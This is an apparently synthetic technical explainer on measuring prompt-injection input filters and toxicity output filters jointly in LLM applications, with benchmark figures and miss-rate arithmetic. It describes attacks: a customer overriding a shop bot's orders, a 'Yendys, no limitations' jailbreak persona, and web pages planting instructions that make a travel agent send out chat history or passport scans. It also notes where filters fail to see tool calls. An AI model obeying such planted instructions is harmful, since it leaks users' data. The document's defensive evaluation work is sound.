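# Measuring input and output filters together in LLM applications: joint coverage of prompt injection and toxic output

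## How the two filters fit into an application

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text in reply. Applications that use one, from customer-service chatbots to agents that browse the web and operate other software, often filter both its input and its output. The input filter checks text before it reaches the model, usually to catch prompt injection, which is text meant to make the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The output filter checks the model's output before it reaches a user or another program, usually to catch toxic or otherwise harmful text.

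If a team installs an input filter and an output filter, and each maker reports that its filter detects 90% of attacks, the team still cannot tell what share of attacks gets past both. The makers probably used different test sets, since the two filters cover different failures. Even if both rates came from the same test set, the pair together could miss anywhere from none of the attacks to one in ten. Anyone measuring the pair first needs to know what each filter receives and which event each percentage counts.

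### One request, step by step

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as one expression:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

P is the prompt, and the expression reads from the inside out. The inner filter returns P unchanged if it finds nothing wrong, and otherwise returns a block, written ⊥, or a stock reply. If the prompt passes, the model generates a response, which the outer filter checks in the same way. Xin and colleagues use the same filter in both positions, but an application may well use two different ones.

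In a working application, P has several parts. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's report, the application adds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation and the report itself, which it fetches from a file store or the web. How much of this the input filter reads depends on how the developer has set it up. Microsoft documents that its chat interface, by default, checks the latest user message for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, with injection checks as an option. It also advises developers to mark the parts of the prompt, because detection works better when the system can tell them apart. A developer can also check the user's message before the application retrieves anything, as AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* suggests for document-search systems. A filter placed there never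 reads the supplier's report, so the retrieved text needs a separate check.

Agents complicate the path because the text a tool returns is new input for the model. Microsoft's Foundry platform therefore lets developers scan at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool points apply only to agents and are still in preview. If a developer turns on violence detection for user input and output but not for the tool points, text moving to and from the tools is not scanned for violence. An agent's own settings replace those of its underlying model, so a score for the model's filters does not necessarily apply to the agent.

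A request normally ends when the input filter blocks it. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, evaluates the input first and evaluates the model's response only if the input passes. If the input fails, AWS returns a message the developer wrote beforehand and discards the model's output. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft tells developers to expect either an error on the call or a response that lists "content_filter" as its reason for ending.

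Other systems act on a smaller piece of the request. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which presents Meta's open-source guardrail framework, describes a travel-planning agent that reads a web page containing a planted instruction. If the input filter flags the page, the framework drops it from the model's context, and the agent can plan the trip from its other sources. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes options such as redacting text, making the model try again, and holding a tool call until someone approves it.

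When the output filter blocks a reply, the application usually shows a safe one instead. Streaming, where the user sees text as the model writes it, complicates this. The gateway sold by Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, holds each batch of text until the guardrail allows it, but if a later batch fails, the user keeps the earlier ones. The user may therefore have read part of a response that is logged as blocked. The same gateway rejects any request whose check it cannot complete. This is a cautious default, but a tester who counts every rejection as a detection would overstate how much the filter catches, because some rejections are due to filter outages.

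When the input filter blocks a request, the output filter has nothing to check, so the ordinary logs contain no output verdict for that request. AWS and Microsoft both offer a way around this. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" action that reports a finding without acting on it. Microsoft's equivalent, "annotate", works for models but not for agents. Running every filter this way on every request is called shadow mode.

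### Injection, jailbreaks, toxicity and harmful content

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a direct prompting attack as one in which the attacker is the system's main user. The attack is a direct prompt injection when that user adds instructions to higher-trust ones, such as the developer's system prompt. For example, a shop's AI assistant has orders to discuss only garden tools, and a customer tells it to forget those orders and write a poem about the sea. The customer need not mean any harm. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks for LLM applications, also counts input that accidentally alters the model's behaviour.

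In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the model will read, such as a document or a web page, and the user may not know that it contains an instruction. Microsoft gives the example of a line in a document that tells the assistant to announce a security breach on the company blog. If the supplier's report contained that line, the employee who asked for a summary would have no part in the attack.

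NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get past restrictions on what the model may produce. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user tells a chatbot that it is now called Yendys and has no limitations.

Sources disagree on how prompt injection and jailbreaking are related. An older version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry treated "direct prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as two names for the same thing, while the 2025 version makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. The developer Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, his note on an earlier NIST report, called it a misclassification to put jailbreaking under prompt injection. NIST's 2025 text places both under the broader heading of direct prompting attacks. The disagreement matters in practice because a vendor's "prompt injection detection rate"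 may come mostly from jailbreak prompts typed by users, in which case it gives little information about detecting instructions in a retrieved report.

Toxicity is a looser term that ordinarily means insulting, hateful or abusive language, such as a support bot calling a customer an idiot. Harmful content is a wider category that covers anything the operator's policy forbids the application to produce. A polite guide to breaking into a cash machine is harmful, even though it contains no insults. Product categories don't match the ordinary meaning of toxicity exactly. Redpanda lists Bedrock's content categories as hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, plus prompt attacks, and only the first two correspond closely to toxicity.

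Many studies test harmful content in general. Xin and colleagues, for example, merged five existing benchmarks and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful prompts in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Their detection rates therefore cover a mix of categories, and a filter that does well overall could still do poorly on insults. A team mainly worried about abusive replies needs the detection rate for that category.

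Several current products filter input. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields, with one detector for the user's message and another for third-party documents. Meta's PromptGuard 2 is an open model that scans both user prompts and untrusted data. Chennabasappa and colleagues released it in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Bedrock's prompt-attack category evaluates only input.

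On the output side, Azure OpenAI has a content filter, although Microsoft runs both the prompt and the completion through its classifiers. Bedrock's remaining content categories can also work in either direction. Meta's CodeShield is a more specialised output filter that scans model-written code for security flaws, not toxicity. A product's name alone therefore doesn't establish which side of the model it guards in a given application.

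### Four events that a test has to keep apart

Reports of filter tests tend to conflate four events: the input is an attack, a filter flags it, the model complies, and harm results. The line in the supplier's report, for example, is an attack whatever happens next, because somebody planted it to redirect the assistant. The input filter may or may not flag it. The model may follow the line and prepare a blog post, or it may just mention in its summary that the report contains an odd instruction. If it prepares the post, harm results only if the post is published, which an output filter or an employee with approval rights could still prevent.

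A filter can also flag content without blocking it. Microsoft returns separate "detected" and "filtered" values for each check, and a request can come back with "detected" true and "filtered" false.

Harm can occur without an attack. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a popular, well-meant example of database code on the web and copies its security hole. The page contains no injection to detect, so only the output check on the generated code can catch the problem.

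Xin and colleagues build the distinction into their definition of a successful attack, which has to meet three conditions at once:

- Filter(P) = 0, meaning that the input filter does not flag the prompt;
- Filter(LLM(P)) = 0, meaning that the output filter does not flag the response;
- Judge = 1, meaning that a judge, which is a person or model that reads the result afterwards, finds that it fulfils the harmful goal.

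The share of cases that meet the first two conditions is the joint miss rate, also called the pass rate. The share that meets all three is the residual harm rate. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and evaluation of guardrails against jailbreaks, makes much the same distinction between the rate at which attacks pass a guardrail and the attack success rate.

Attacks can pass both filters without producing harmful output. Xin and colleagues ran a published jailbreak method, DeepInception, against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used the method's official implementation without tuning it against the filters, and they note that a limited query budget ruled out large-scale attack attempts. OpenAI's moderation filter, applied to both prompts and responses, flagged 73% of the prompts and none of the responses, so 27% of the attempts, or roughly 113 of 417, passed both checks. Yet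 the attack success rate, measured without any filter, was 0.00, meaning that GPT-4, the judge, considered none of the model's responses harmful. If the judge was right, the output filter had nothing to detect, and its detection rate of zero was correct.

### What a detection rate counts

Scoring a single filter means comparing its verdicts with the true labels. Xin and colleagues did this for Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, on their 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless counterparts, with no jailbreak applied. It flagged 96% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. Converting those rounded rates into counts gives approximately this table, known as a confusion matrix:

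| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 400 (true positives) | 17 (false negatives) | 417 |
| Harmless prompt | 25 (false positives) | 392 (true negatives) | 417 |

The top row gives the detection rate, 400 out of 417. The bottom row gives the false block rate, 25 out of 417, if the application blocks everything the filter flags. Filters in the study wrongly flagged some harmless prompts, including a request for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely.

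Neither row means much without the other. In the same test, Meta's original Prompt Guard, from 2024, flagged every harmful prompt, a detection rate of 100%. But it also flagged every harmless one, so it did no better than a program that labels all text an attack.

Many filters compute a score for each text and flag it if the score is above a threshold set by the developer. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate requests. A threshold and the resulting rates of caught attacks and stopped legitimate requests make up an operating point, and detection rates are only comparable at similar operating points. Chennabasappa and colleagues compared two filters on Meta's private benchmark of English prompts. On a measure that averages over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, the old Prompt Guard scored 0.987 and the larger version of PromptGuard 2 scored 0.98. When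 the thresholds were set so that each model flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the old model caught 21.2% of the attacks and the new one caught 97.5%. These are Meta's own figures, on data that outsiders cannot inspect, but the two measures disagree regardless of which model is better.

Products sometimes present the threshold as a named level, and the names can mislead. In Microsoft's table of severity settings, "Low" flags content of low severity and above, while "High" flags only the most severe content. Yet the table labels Low the least restrictive setting and High the most restrictive, the reverse of what those descriptions imply. A team that picked High to be strict would get the setting that flags least.

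## Which failures each filter can and cannot catch

A filter's threshold matters only for failures the filter can detect. To detect a failure, the filter must receive the text in which it appears and be designed to catch that kind of failure. An injection detector that never receives the supplier's report cannot find the instruction planted in it, however accurate the detector is. A toxicity filter could receive the report, the summary and the resulting blog post and correctly pass all three, because none of them contains insults.

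### A coverage table

The table below applies these two conditions to six failures. "Yes" means a filter could catch the failure in principle. Finding out how often it does requires testing.

| Failure mode | Injection detector on the input | Toxicity or harm filter on the reply | Another check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct injection:** a customer tells the garden-tool assistant to forget its orders and write a poem about the sea | Yes. The message contains the overriding instruction. | No. The poem is harmless. | A check that replies stay on topic |
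| **Indirect injection that ends in a well-formed tool call:** a web page tells a travel agent to send the user's chat history to a stranger | Yes, if it reads the page. The user's own message is innocent. | No. The call contains nothing toxic, and a filter on the final reply never receives it. | A check on the tool call, or a monitor that compares the agent's steps with the user's request |
| **Jailbreak with harmful output:** a user gives a chatbot an unrestricted persona and gets a guide to breaking into a cash machine | Yes, if it covers jailbreaks as well as injections. | Yes, if it covers crime as well as abuse. | A harm filter on the input |
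| **Toxic output from an innocent prompt:** a customer asks about a refund and the bot calls him an idiot | No. The message contains no attack. | Yes. The insult is in the reply. | Human review of replies |
| **Toxic user message with a civil reply:** a customer calls the bot an idiot and the bot answers politely | No. An insult is not an instruction. | No. The reply is civil. | A toxicity filter on the input |
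| **Leaked data:** a reply includes another customer's phone number | Only if an injection caused the leak. | No. A phone number is not toxic. | A scanner for personal data and passwords |

Installing both filters provides two layers of defence only against jailbreaks, where one filter can catch what the other misses. For each of the other failures in the table, only one filter can help or neither can.

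A tool call is a structured request from the model to other software, for example to fetch a web address. In the second row, the address is valid but contains the user's data, so the request looks like any other. A filter trained on abusive language would not flag it, and many output filters would never receive it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), a developers' report on an open output filter, excludes tool calls from the filter's scope except as text that appears in the response. A similar gap exists on the input side. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), a report on a small guard for both requests and replies, puts an instruction in a retrieved document out of scope if the application never passes the document to the guard.

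A model can leak data by accident, for example by copying the wrong line from a customer database. The input then contains no attack, so only a check on the output can catch the leak. Wang and colleagues describe a detector that uses regular expressions (fixed patterns of characters) to find phone numbers and email addresses. It matches the format of a phone number but does not identify the owner, so it would also flag a reply that correctly confirms the customer's own number.

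Operators differ on whether a toxic message that gets a civil reply counts as a failure. The operator of a complaints line expects angry customers and wants them to get an answer, so a toxicity filter on the input would mostly produce false blocks. The operator of a children's game may want to block the same message. A team has to decide whether this counts as a failure in its application before it can label the test case.

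Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* has a table that matches five risks to four scanners in the LlamaFirewall guardrail framework. The scanners are PromptGuard, CodeShield, a regex scanner and AlignmentCheck, which follows an agent's steps and looks for departures from the user's request.

This table divides indirect injection more finely than the one above. Meta lists PromptGuard, the regex scanner and AlignmentCheck for planted text that reads like a jailbreak, such as an order to override the model's guardrails. It lists only AlignmentCheck for a travel site's response that tells the agent to send passport scans to an outside address so that it can plan the holiday better. So by Meta's account, an injection detector on the input covers some planted instructions but not others, and a detection rate for "indirect injection" depends on which kind the test set contains.

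The same document also describes the attack on the travel-planning agent after it passes the input filter. If PromptGuard misses the instruction on the web page, AlignmentCheck may detect that the agent is starting to summarise the user's chat history. The last step is the web request that sends the summary to the attacker. Meta names no further scanner for this step, noting only that the agent never reaches it if an earlier scanner triggers. If both miss, the request goes out. The example is hypothetical and gives no miss rates. None of the framework's four scanners checks for toxic replies, which an operator may also worry about.

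### Injection detection and toxicity detection are different tasks

A classifier trained on harmful requests is unlikely to recognise an injection such as the customer's demand for a poem about the sea, which contains nothing harmful. An injection classifier is also unlikely to flag a plain request for a drug recipe, because the request contains no attempt to override instructions. Researchers have tested each type of classifier on the other type of text.

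*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compared guards on user prompts labeled safe or unsafe in three datasets. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 scored 8.5 on Aegis 2.0, 41.2 on WildGuardMix and 34.2 on ToxicChat. GuardReasoner-8B, a model that looks for harmful content, scored 83.1, 89.0 and 74.8.

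These are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of a filter's flags that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Scores here are multiplied by 100, so a perfect filter scores 100. PromptGuard 2 scored 8.5 on Aegis 2.0, which would mean it found about 4% of the unsafe prompts if every flag it raised were correct. Yet the same version caught 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's own benchmark. It probably scored higher on WildGuardMix because that dataset includes adversarial prompts, some of which likely use the jailbreak phrasing it is meant to detect.

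Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards through nineteen groups of tests, only one of which consists of prompt injections. Five injection detectors, including both sizes of PromptGuard 2, had overall scores below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. In a group with both harmful and harmless texts, a guard scores zero if it misses every harmful text or flags every harmless one, and the overall score is a geometric mean, so a few near-zero groups can lower it a lot. The error rates are easier to interpret, with one injection-focused detector missing 98.9% of the harmful texts and two others wrongly flagging 77.6% and 100% of the harmless ones. The overall score doesn't distinguish between these opposite ways of failing at the wider task.

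Wang and colleagues also tested the reverse case, giving content guardrails 203 injection samples from a public dataset. These guardrails are language models, so an injection could in theory make them stop classifying and print something irrelevant. They all kept classifying, but Wang and colleagues judged their ability to filter out the injections "modest at best". The samples were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the guardrails, so the test gives little evidence of how they would perform against a determined attacker.

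Content guards did better on the set of 4,417 English injection attacks that Oblakov and colleagues used. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B flagged 90% of them, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 83% and Llama Guard 4 flagged 66%. These attacks were also fixed in advance. The set contains no harmless messages, so the figures don't measure false alarms and can't be compared with F1 scores.

The two results may differ because of what the injections ask for. If an injection asks for something dangerous, a content guard can flag the danger without detecting the override. If it asks for a poem about the sea, the guard has no harmful content to flag. Some content guards are also partly injection detectors. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's built-in policy, for example, includes jailbreaks and prompt injection among the things it should flag. A team that relies on a content guard to catch injections should test it on injections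 with harmless goals.

A filter's low score on inputs outside its purpose shows the limits of its coverage. If a prompt in Aegis 2.0 plainly asks how to make a drug, an injection detector is right to pass it, and the pass counts as a miss only because the dataset labels harm. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the detector's score does not measure harm. Catching these prompts takes a second filter that looks for harmful content. A score of 8.5 on injections, however, would have been a defect in PromptGuard 2. This distinction matters when a team pools its test cases, because a set made up mostly of plain harmful requests would make a good injection detector look useless.

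### Harmful prompts and harmful replies

Toxicity and other harmful content can appear in the prompt or the response, and whether one is harmful does not determine whether the other is. In examples from Lenin and colleagues, a request for arson techniques is harmful, but a reply that refuses, or that explains how investigators examine a fire, is safe. Conversely, a question about a pesticide's toxicity is harmless, but the model's answer may turn, several paragraphs in, into a method for making a poison. They therefore label each response by its own content, regardless of the prompt's label.

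Two labels give four kinds of conversation:

| | Harmless reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompt** | Ordinary traffic. A flag on either side is a false alarm. | Only the output filter has anything to catch. |
| **Harmful prompt** | The input filter should flag the prompt, and the output filter should pass the reply. | Both filters have something to catch. |

The bottom left cell is easy to score incorrectly. A tester who labels the whole conversation "harmful" would count a miss whenever the output filter correctly passes a refusal. The opposite mistake is to count it as a success when the output filter flags the refusal.

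A tester needs conversations with labels on both the prompt and the response to fill all four cells. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) uses nine prompt benchmarks and eight response benchmarks, and five names appear on both lists: WildGuardTest, Aegis 2.0, HarmBench, XSTest and ExpGuardTest. It uses ToxicChat and the OpenAI Moderation set only for prompts, and BeaverTails and SafeRLHF only for responses. PolyGuardPrompts, which Lenin and colleagues use for their multilingual filter, also has labels for both prompts and responses, on 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages.

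A dataset can appear on both lists and still lack some of the four combinations. The Aegis 2.0 test set has 1,964 labelled prompts but only 813 labelled replies in the version that Lenin and colleagues use. HarmBench contains replies to requests for harmful behaviour, so it leaves the top row empty, including the one cell in which the output filter works alone. About 57% of the replies in the BeaverTails test set are unsafe, compared with 17% of the 1,689 in WildGuardTest. Counting the conversations in each cell before a test shows whether there are enough to measure the filters there.

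Oblakov and colleagues built a small set that isolates the bottom row: 156 Russian dialogues in which every prompt is an attack, with separate labels on the replies. They held it out during development and ran the finished guard on it once. The guard flagged 142 of the 156 prompts and 66 of the 85 harmful replies. It also flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies, 22 of which were refusals. Many of the replies continue a role-play that the attacker started, and this unusual style may have contributed to the errors. On another of the developers' sets, the guard wrongly flagged only 4% of safe replies. An output filter that looks precise on ordinary conversations may therefore raise many false alarms when conversations contain attacks.

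#### Does the output filter need to read the prompt?

Some replies are harmful only in context. Lenin and colleagues point out that "Sure, here is the recipe" could introduce a recipe for soup or instructions for making a bomb. If a user asks whether everyone from a certain country is a thief, the reply "Yes, absolutely" is hateful, but a filter that checks only the reply cannot detect that.

Context can also prevent false blocks. Wang and colleagues ran the same guard, WildGuard, in two positions on a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic. It wrongly flagged more than 10% of them when it read only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it read the prompt and the reply together. Part of the improvement may come from seeing a harmless reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the prompt.

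An output filter that also reads the prompt may learn to judge the prompt and ignore the reply. Lenin and colleagues found this in the first version of their output filter. They tested it on matched pairs, in which the same prompt has a safe reply and an unsafe one, so the prompt alone can't distinguish them. The filter got 13.9% of the pairs right. They trace the problem to the training data, in which almost 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token (a word or piece of a word). The filter could therefore do well in training by deciding before it had read any of the reply.

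An output filter that judges the prompt rather than the reply repeats the input filter's work and is likely to miss the same cases. It is also unlikely to catch a harmful reply to a harmless prompt, which is where the application needs it most.

An early repair also did well on a misleading test. Lenin and colleagues trained the filter on matched pairs of safe and unsafe replies, and its accuracy on such pairs rose to 88%, but its average F1 on six ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Different models had written the safe and unsafe replies, so the filter may have learned to tell the models' writing styles apart. For the released version, one model wrote both replies in each pair, and the average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The developers used errors on the same six benchmarks to design the new training data, so the improvement on fresh data could be smaller, even though they kept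 the benchmark texts out of the training data.

#### How guards compare on the two sides

A guard that does well on prompts does not necessarily do well on replies. Oblakov and colleagues scored fifteen guards separately on each side of Aegis 2.0. The table gives F1 scores for seven of them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 0.86 | 0.84 |
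| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.5 billion | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 15 billion | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.71 | 0.63 |

PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol scores 3 points higher than OpenGuardrails on prompts but 14 points lower on replies. A team that used prompt scores alone to choose one guard for both positions could end up with a weak output filter. The drop in scores from prompts to replies is harder to interpret, because the two sets contain different texts and different shares of harmful ones, and F1 depends on that share.

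The maker of HiveTraceGuard-Pro ran this comparison, testing each guard once, and no outside group has replicated it. At least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 prompts overlap with that guard's training data. When Oblakov and colleagues removed 199 exact matches, the guard's prompt score barely changed, and a stricter overlap filter lowered it by about 1.4 points. At least 27.1% of the Russian injection set overlaps with the training data, so the guard's 99.9% detection rate there is a poor guide to how well it would detect new attacks. The English set is a translation of the same items, and the overlap check cannot match texts across languages, so the English score may be inflated as well.

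The guards also judged each reply without its prompt, which could put a guard that normally reads both at a disadvantage. The format made little difference for HiveTraceGuard-Pro on this dataset. Its average F1 over safe and unsafe replies fell from 0.807 to 0.799 when its developers switched to the conversational format they recommend for real use. They did not report this check for the other guards.

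### When the flag comes too late

In a streaming application, where a filter flags a response matters as much as whether it flags it. If a support bot insults a customer in its second sentence and the filter flags the insult during the third, it is too late to keep the customer from seeing it.

Applications can avoid this by holding text back. The safest way is to wait for the complete response, but then the user sees nothing until the model finishes. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which the filter checks each completed sentence while the model keeps writing, and the application releases only sentences that pass. *ADTGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) checks every token before release.

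Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open guard, also works token by token. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it first labels the user's prompt, and the application decides whether to continue. The guard then checks each token of the reply as the model generates it. Whether this prevents harm depends on whether the application waits for the verdict before displaying the token. Waiting slows the reply. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that running the guard beside a model of the same size, for a single user on one graphics card, added 84% to 89% to the time per token.

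Zibakhsh and colleagues also measured how long such filters take to flag unsafe text, as the median number of tokens between the start of the unsafe text and the first flag. They used 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence, and fed them to each filter one token at a time. They set the thresholds so that each filter flagged at most 5% or 1% of a separate set of safe responses. SingProbe reads the main model's internal states, and ToRA is the method they propose.

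| Filter | Detected, 5% limit | Delay, 5% limit | Detected, 1% limit | Delay, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |

Seven tokens is about five English words, and seventeen is about thirteen. An insult fits easily into either, so the flag can come too late to stop it. Working instructions for something dangerous usually take longer, so a flag after seventeen tokens may still prevent most of the damage. The stricter limit on false alarms, 1%, makes the filters slower and less sensitive. Under that limit, Qwen3Guard-Stream never flagged 39% of the unsafe responses.

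The delays are approximate. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which uses the same 813 responses, points out that a marked sentence typically begins with neutral words before the harm starts. Some of the seven tokens may therefore have been harmless. The detection rates are too generous, because they include flags outside the unsafe passage. At the 5% limit, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected 84.7% of the responses, but its first flag fell within the marked passage in only 77.1%. The false alarm limit also did not hold on BeaverTails, where the guard flagged 8.6% of safe responses at the nominal 5% setting.

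Filters with similar detection rates can differ greatly in how quickly they fire. In a trial run, Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA without labels marking where the harm began. This version detected 85.0% of the unsafe responses, slightly more than the final version, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5. A test of a streaming application should therefore record what the user had already seen when the filter fired. Zibakhsh and colleagues replayed stored responses, so their figures exclude network and display delays.

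A filter that fires earlier has to judge unfinished text. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a reply that starts "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which might continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. According to *FreoStream* (2026), because streaming filters can't see the rest of the reply, they block too much harmless text on sensitive subjects and protect less well against jailbreaks.

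Many streaming filters wait for more than one suspicious token to avoid flagging a reply too hastily, so they can miss short harmful replies. The English filter from Lenin and colleagues gives each token a probability of being unsafe and stops the reply if one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70, so it can flag a one-word reply. Their multilingual filter needs three consecutive tokens at 0.675 or above, so it cannot flag a reply of one or two tokens, such as a short insult to a customer. An average score would hardly show this gap, because such short harmful replies are rare in most test sets.

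## The arithmetic of joint detection

When both filters judge the same set of attacks, each attack falls into one of four groups: both filters flag it, only the input filter does, only the output filter does, or neither does. The number of attacks in each group determines how many the pair catches. This total cannot be calculated from the two filters' separate detection rates alone, because many different sets of counts produce the same two rates.

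### From four counts to one rate

Suppose a team runs both filters in shadow mode on 1,000 attacks and gets these invented results:

| | Output filter flags it | Output filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter flags it | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Input filter passes it | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The input filter's detection rate, a, is 70%, and the output filter's, b, is 60%. Adding them gives 130%, because the sum counts the 450 attacks that both filters flag twice. Subtracting that overlap once gives the joint detection rate, D:

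D = a + b − both = 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.85

The same answer comes from following the attacks through the application in order. The input filter stops 700 and lets 300 through. The output filter flags 150 of those 300, so its incremental detection rate is 50%:

D = a + (1 − a) × incremental detection rate = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85

A team can use this chain form without shadow mode, because it requires no output verdict on the requests that the input filter blocked. It does require the incremental rate. Using the output filter's overall rate of 60% instead gives 88%, which is too high because the output filter in this example does worse on the attacks that the input filter missed than on attacks in general.

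The output filter is still useful despite that overlap. A second safeguard improves coverage whenever it blocks anything that the first one admits (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*). Here the gain is 15 percentage points, compared with the 18 that the overall rate would suggest.

The chain form also shows how to choose a second filter. Suppose an input filter catches 800 of 1,000 attacks, and a team is considering two output filters. The first catches 700 of the 1,000, but only 40 of the 200 that the input filter missed. The second catches only 300 of the 1,000, but 120 of those 200. Adding the first would bring joint detection to 84%, while adding the second would bring it to 92%.

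If the team has only a and b, it can still put limits on D:

max(a, b) ≤ D ≤ min(1, a + b)

The pair's detection rate, D, is at least that of the better filter alone. It is at most the sum of the two filters' rates, or 100% if the sum is higher, and it reaches this maximum when the filters flag as few of the same attacks as possible. For rates of 70% and 60%, D is therefore between 70% and 100%. The same formulas apply to legitimate requests, where the share that at least one filter flags is the pair's false block rate.

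### Miss rates and the correlation φ

Misses are often easier to work with. Let p1 be the share of attacks that the input filter misses and p2 the share that the output filter misses, here 30% and 40%. If the misses were statistically independent, the output filter would be equally likely to miss an attack whether or not the input filter had missed it, and the joint miss rate would be p1 × p2, or 12%. In the table, both filters missed 150 of 1,000 attacks, or 15%.

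A correlation term accounts for the difference:

joint miss rate = p1p2 + φ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

φ is the Pearson correlation between two variables, one for each filter, that equal 1 when the filter misses an attack and 0 when it catches the attack. The product of the variables is 1 only when both filters miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p1p2 from that average gives the covariance. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). φ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and rearranging this equation gives the formula above.

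In the example:

φ = (0.15 − 0.12) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.60) = 0.03 / 0.224 ≈ 0.13

When φ is zero, multiplying the filters' miss rates gives their joint miss rate. A positive φ means the filters miss the same attacks more often than independence would imply, and a negative φ means they do so less often.

Correlations usually run from −1 to 1, but the range of φ depends on the two filters' miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that φ cannot reach 1 unless those rates are equal. A correlation of 1 would require the filters to miss exactly the same attacks. If one misses 300 attacks and the other 400, they can share at most 300 misses, which gives a φ of 0.80. If they share none, φ is at its minimum of −0.53. φ can reach −1 only if exactly one filter catches each attack, which requires the miss rates to add up to 100%.

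These limits matter most for strong filters and for pairs of unequal strength. If each filter misses 10%, φ can't fall below −0.11, and at that value the pair catches everything. A φ of only 0.2 raises the same pair's joint miss rate to 2.8%, from 1% if the filters miss independently. If one filter misses 5% and the other 50%, φ can't exceed 0.23, and at that maximum the weaker filter catches nothing that the stronger one missed. A team that compared this 0.23 with another pair's 0.5 could easily conclude, wrongly, that its filters complement each other well.

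The formula also requires both filters to evaluate the same case, which here is a prompt and the model's reply to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who later measured φ between seven LLM safeguards, point out that deployed safeguards run in sequence, so an earlier one can change what a later one receives. If an input filter redacts part of a prompt instead of blocking it, the model may write a different reply, and counts from shadow mode will not apply to the working application.

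#### Other measures of overlap

Researchers who combine classifiers have proposed many alternatives to φ. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures, including the same correlation. Three others also come directly from a two-by-two table. For the table of 1,000 attacks above:

- Yule's Q is (450 × 150 − 250 × 150) / (450 × 150 + 250 × 150), or 0.29. It always has the same sign as φ and is never closer to zero.
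- The disagreement measure is the share of cases that exactly one classifier gets right, here 40%.
- The double-fault measure is the share that both get wrong, here 15%.

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether such measures predict how much a group of classifiers improves on its best member. In simulated groups with equal accuracy and equal dependence between every pair, the measures followed the improvement closely, with rank correlations above 0.93. The relationship was weak on real data. They built 14,700 groups of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, and no measure had a correlation above 0.47 with the improvement. They concluded that the measures had "no useful predictive value" on these data, although the improvements were small and may have been hard to predict.

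Their groups mostly combined the classifiers' outputs by voting or averaging, so two wrong members could overrule a correct one. A pair of filters that blocks whatever either one flags is simpler, because an attack gets through only when both miss it. On a set made up entirely of attacks, the double-fault measure is the joint miss rate, which a team can calculate from the four counts. φ helps explain that rate, but a team should not choose filters by φ alone.

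### Two pairs of filters that both score 50%

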